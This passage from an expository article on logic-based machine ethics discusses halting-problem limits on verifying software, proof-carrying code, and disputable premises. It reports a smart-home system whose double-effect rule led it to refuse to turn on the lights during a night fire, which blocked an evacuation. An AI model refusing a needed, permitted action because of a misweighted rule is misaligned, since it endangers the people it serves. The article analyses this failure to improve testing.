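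No program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If one could, we could write another program that uses it to predict whether it will itself stop, and then does the opposite. This is Alan Turing's halting problem. The robot can catch malicious software by trying inputs until one sends a train the wrong way, but there will be some safe software that it can never confirm to be safe. It must then either detain an innocent engineer forever or sometimes make mistakes.

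The argument is correct, but it is about finding out facts, since the robot in the example knows exactly which norm to apply. A legal system would use a norm that depends on evidence, such as releasing the engineer after 48 hours unless someone has found a fault, and a robot can always follow such a norm. Englert and colleagues also accept that the undecidable cases may be rare and artificial, and they do not claim that humans would do better.

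The robot also doesn't have to judge every possible program. It can refuse to install software that comes without a proof of safety, since checking a finished proof always terminates. Englert and colleagues similarly recommend that the law require manufacturers of intelligent machines to supply a specification and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets it. They worry that governments could otherwise cite the theorem to excuse war crimes by autonomous weapons as unavoidable errors.

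### Disputing the premises

Defenders of the logical approach can accept most of these limits. They answer that explicit premises give people something definite to dispute and correct. In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues quoted Leibniz's hope that philosophers in a dispute would one day say "Let us calculate." In 2024, Bringsjord and colleagues added that even mathematicians dispute their premises. For example, many rejected infinitesimals, the infinitely small quantities that Leibniz used, until Abraham Robinson gave them a rigorous basis.

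Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that is a good test of this answer. Its software used Bentzen's version of the doctrine of double effect. During a fire at night, the house had to turn on the lights so people could see their way out. The developers had given the lights a utility of −1, because they use electricity, and people's safety a utility of 10. The software therefore ruled out the evacuation, because the doctrine forbids using a bad effect, here the lights, as a means to a good one, getting people out.

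Each premise had looked reasonable, and the program had applied the doctrine correctly. Dennis and Fisher conclude that having the people affected read and approve a list of values is not enough. They recommend also testing particular scenarios, such as whether the house always evacuates people during a fire, by day or night.

The developers could find the cause because the premises were explicit. This would have been much harder in a system that had learned its behaviour from data. They still could not agree on what to change. They later leaned towards treating the use of electricity as a separate effect of the lights being on, so that the bad effect would no longer be a means to the evacuation. This may not be enough, because the doctrine also requires a good intended effect, and the simplified model they print gives no intended effect a positive utility. It assigns the utility of 10 to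 people being safe, but the only listed intention is that people leave the house. The house would still not evacuate people until someone corrected that premise too.
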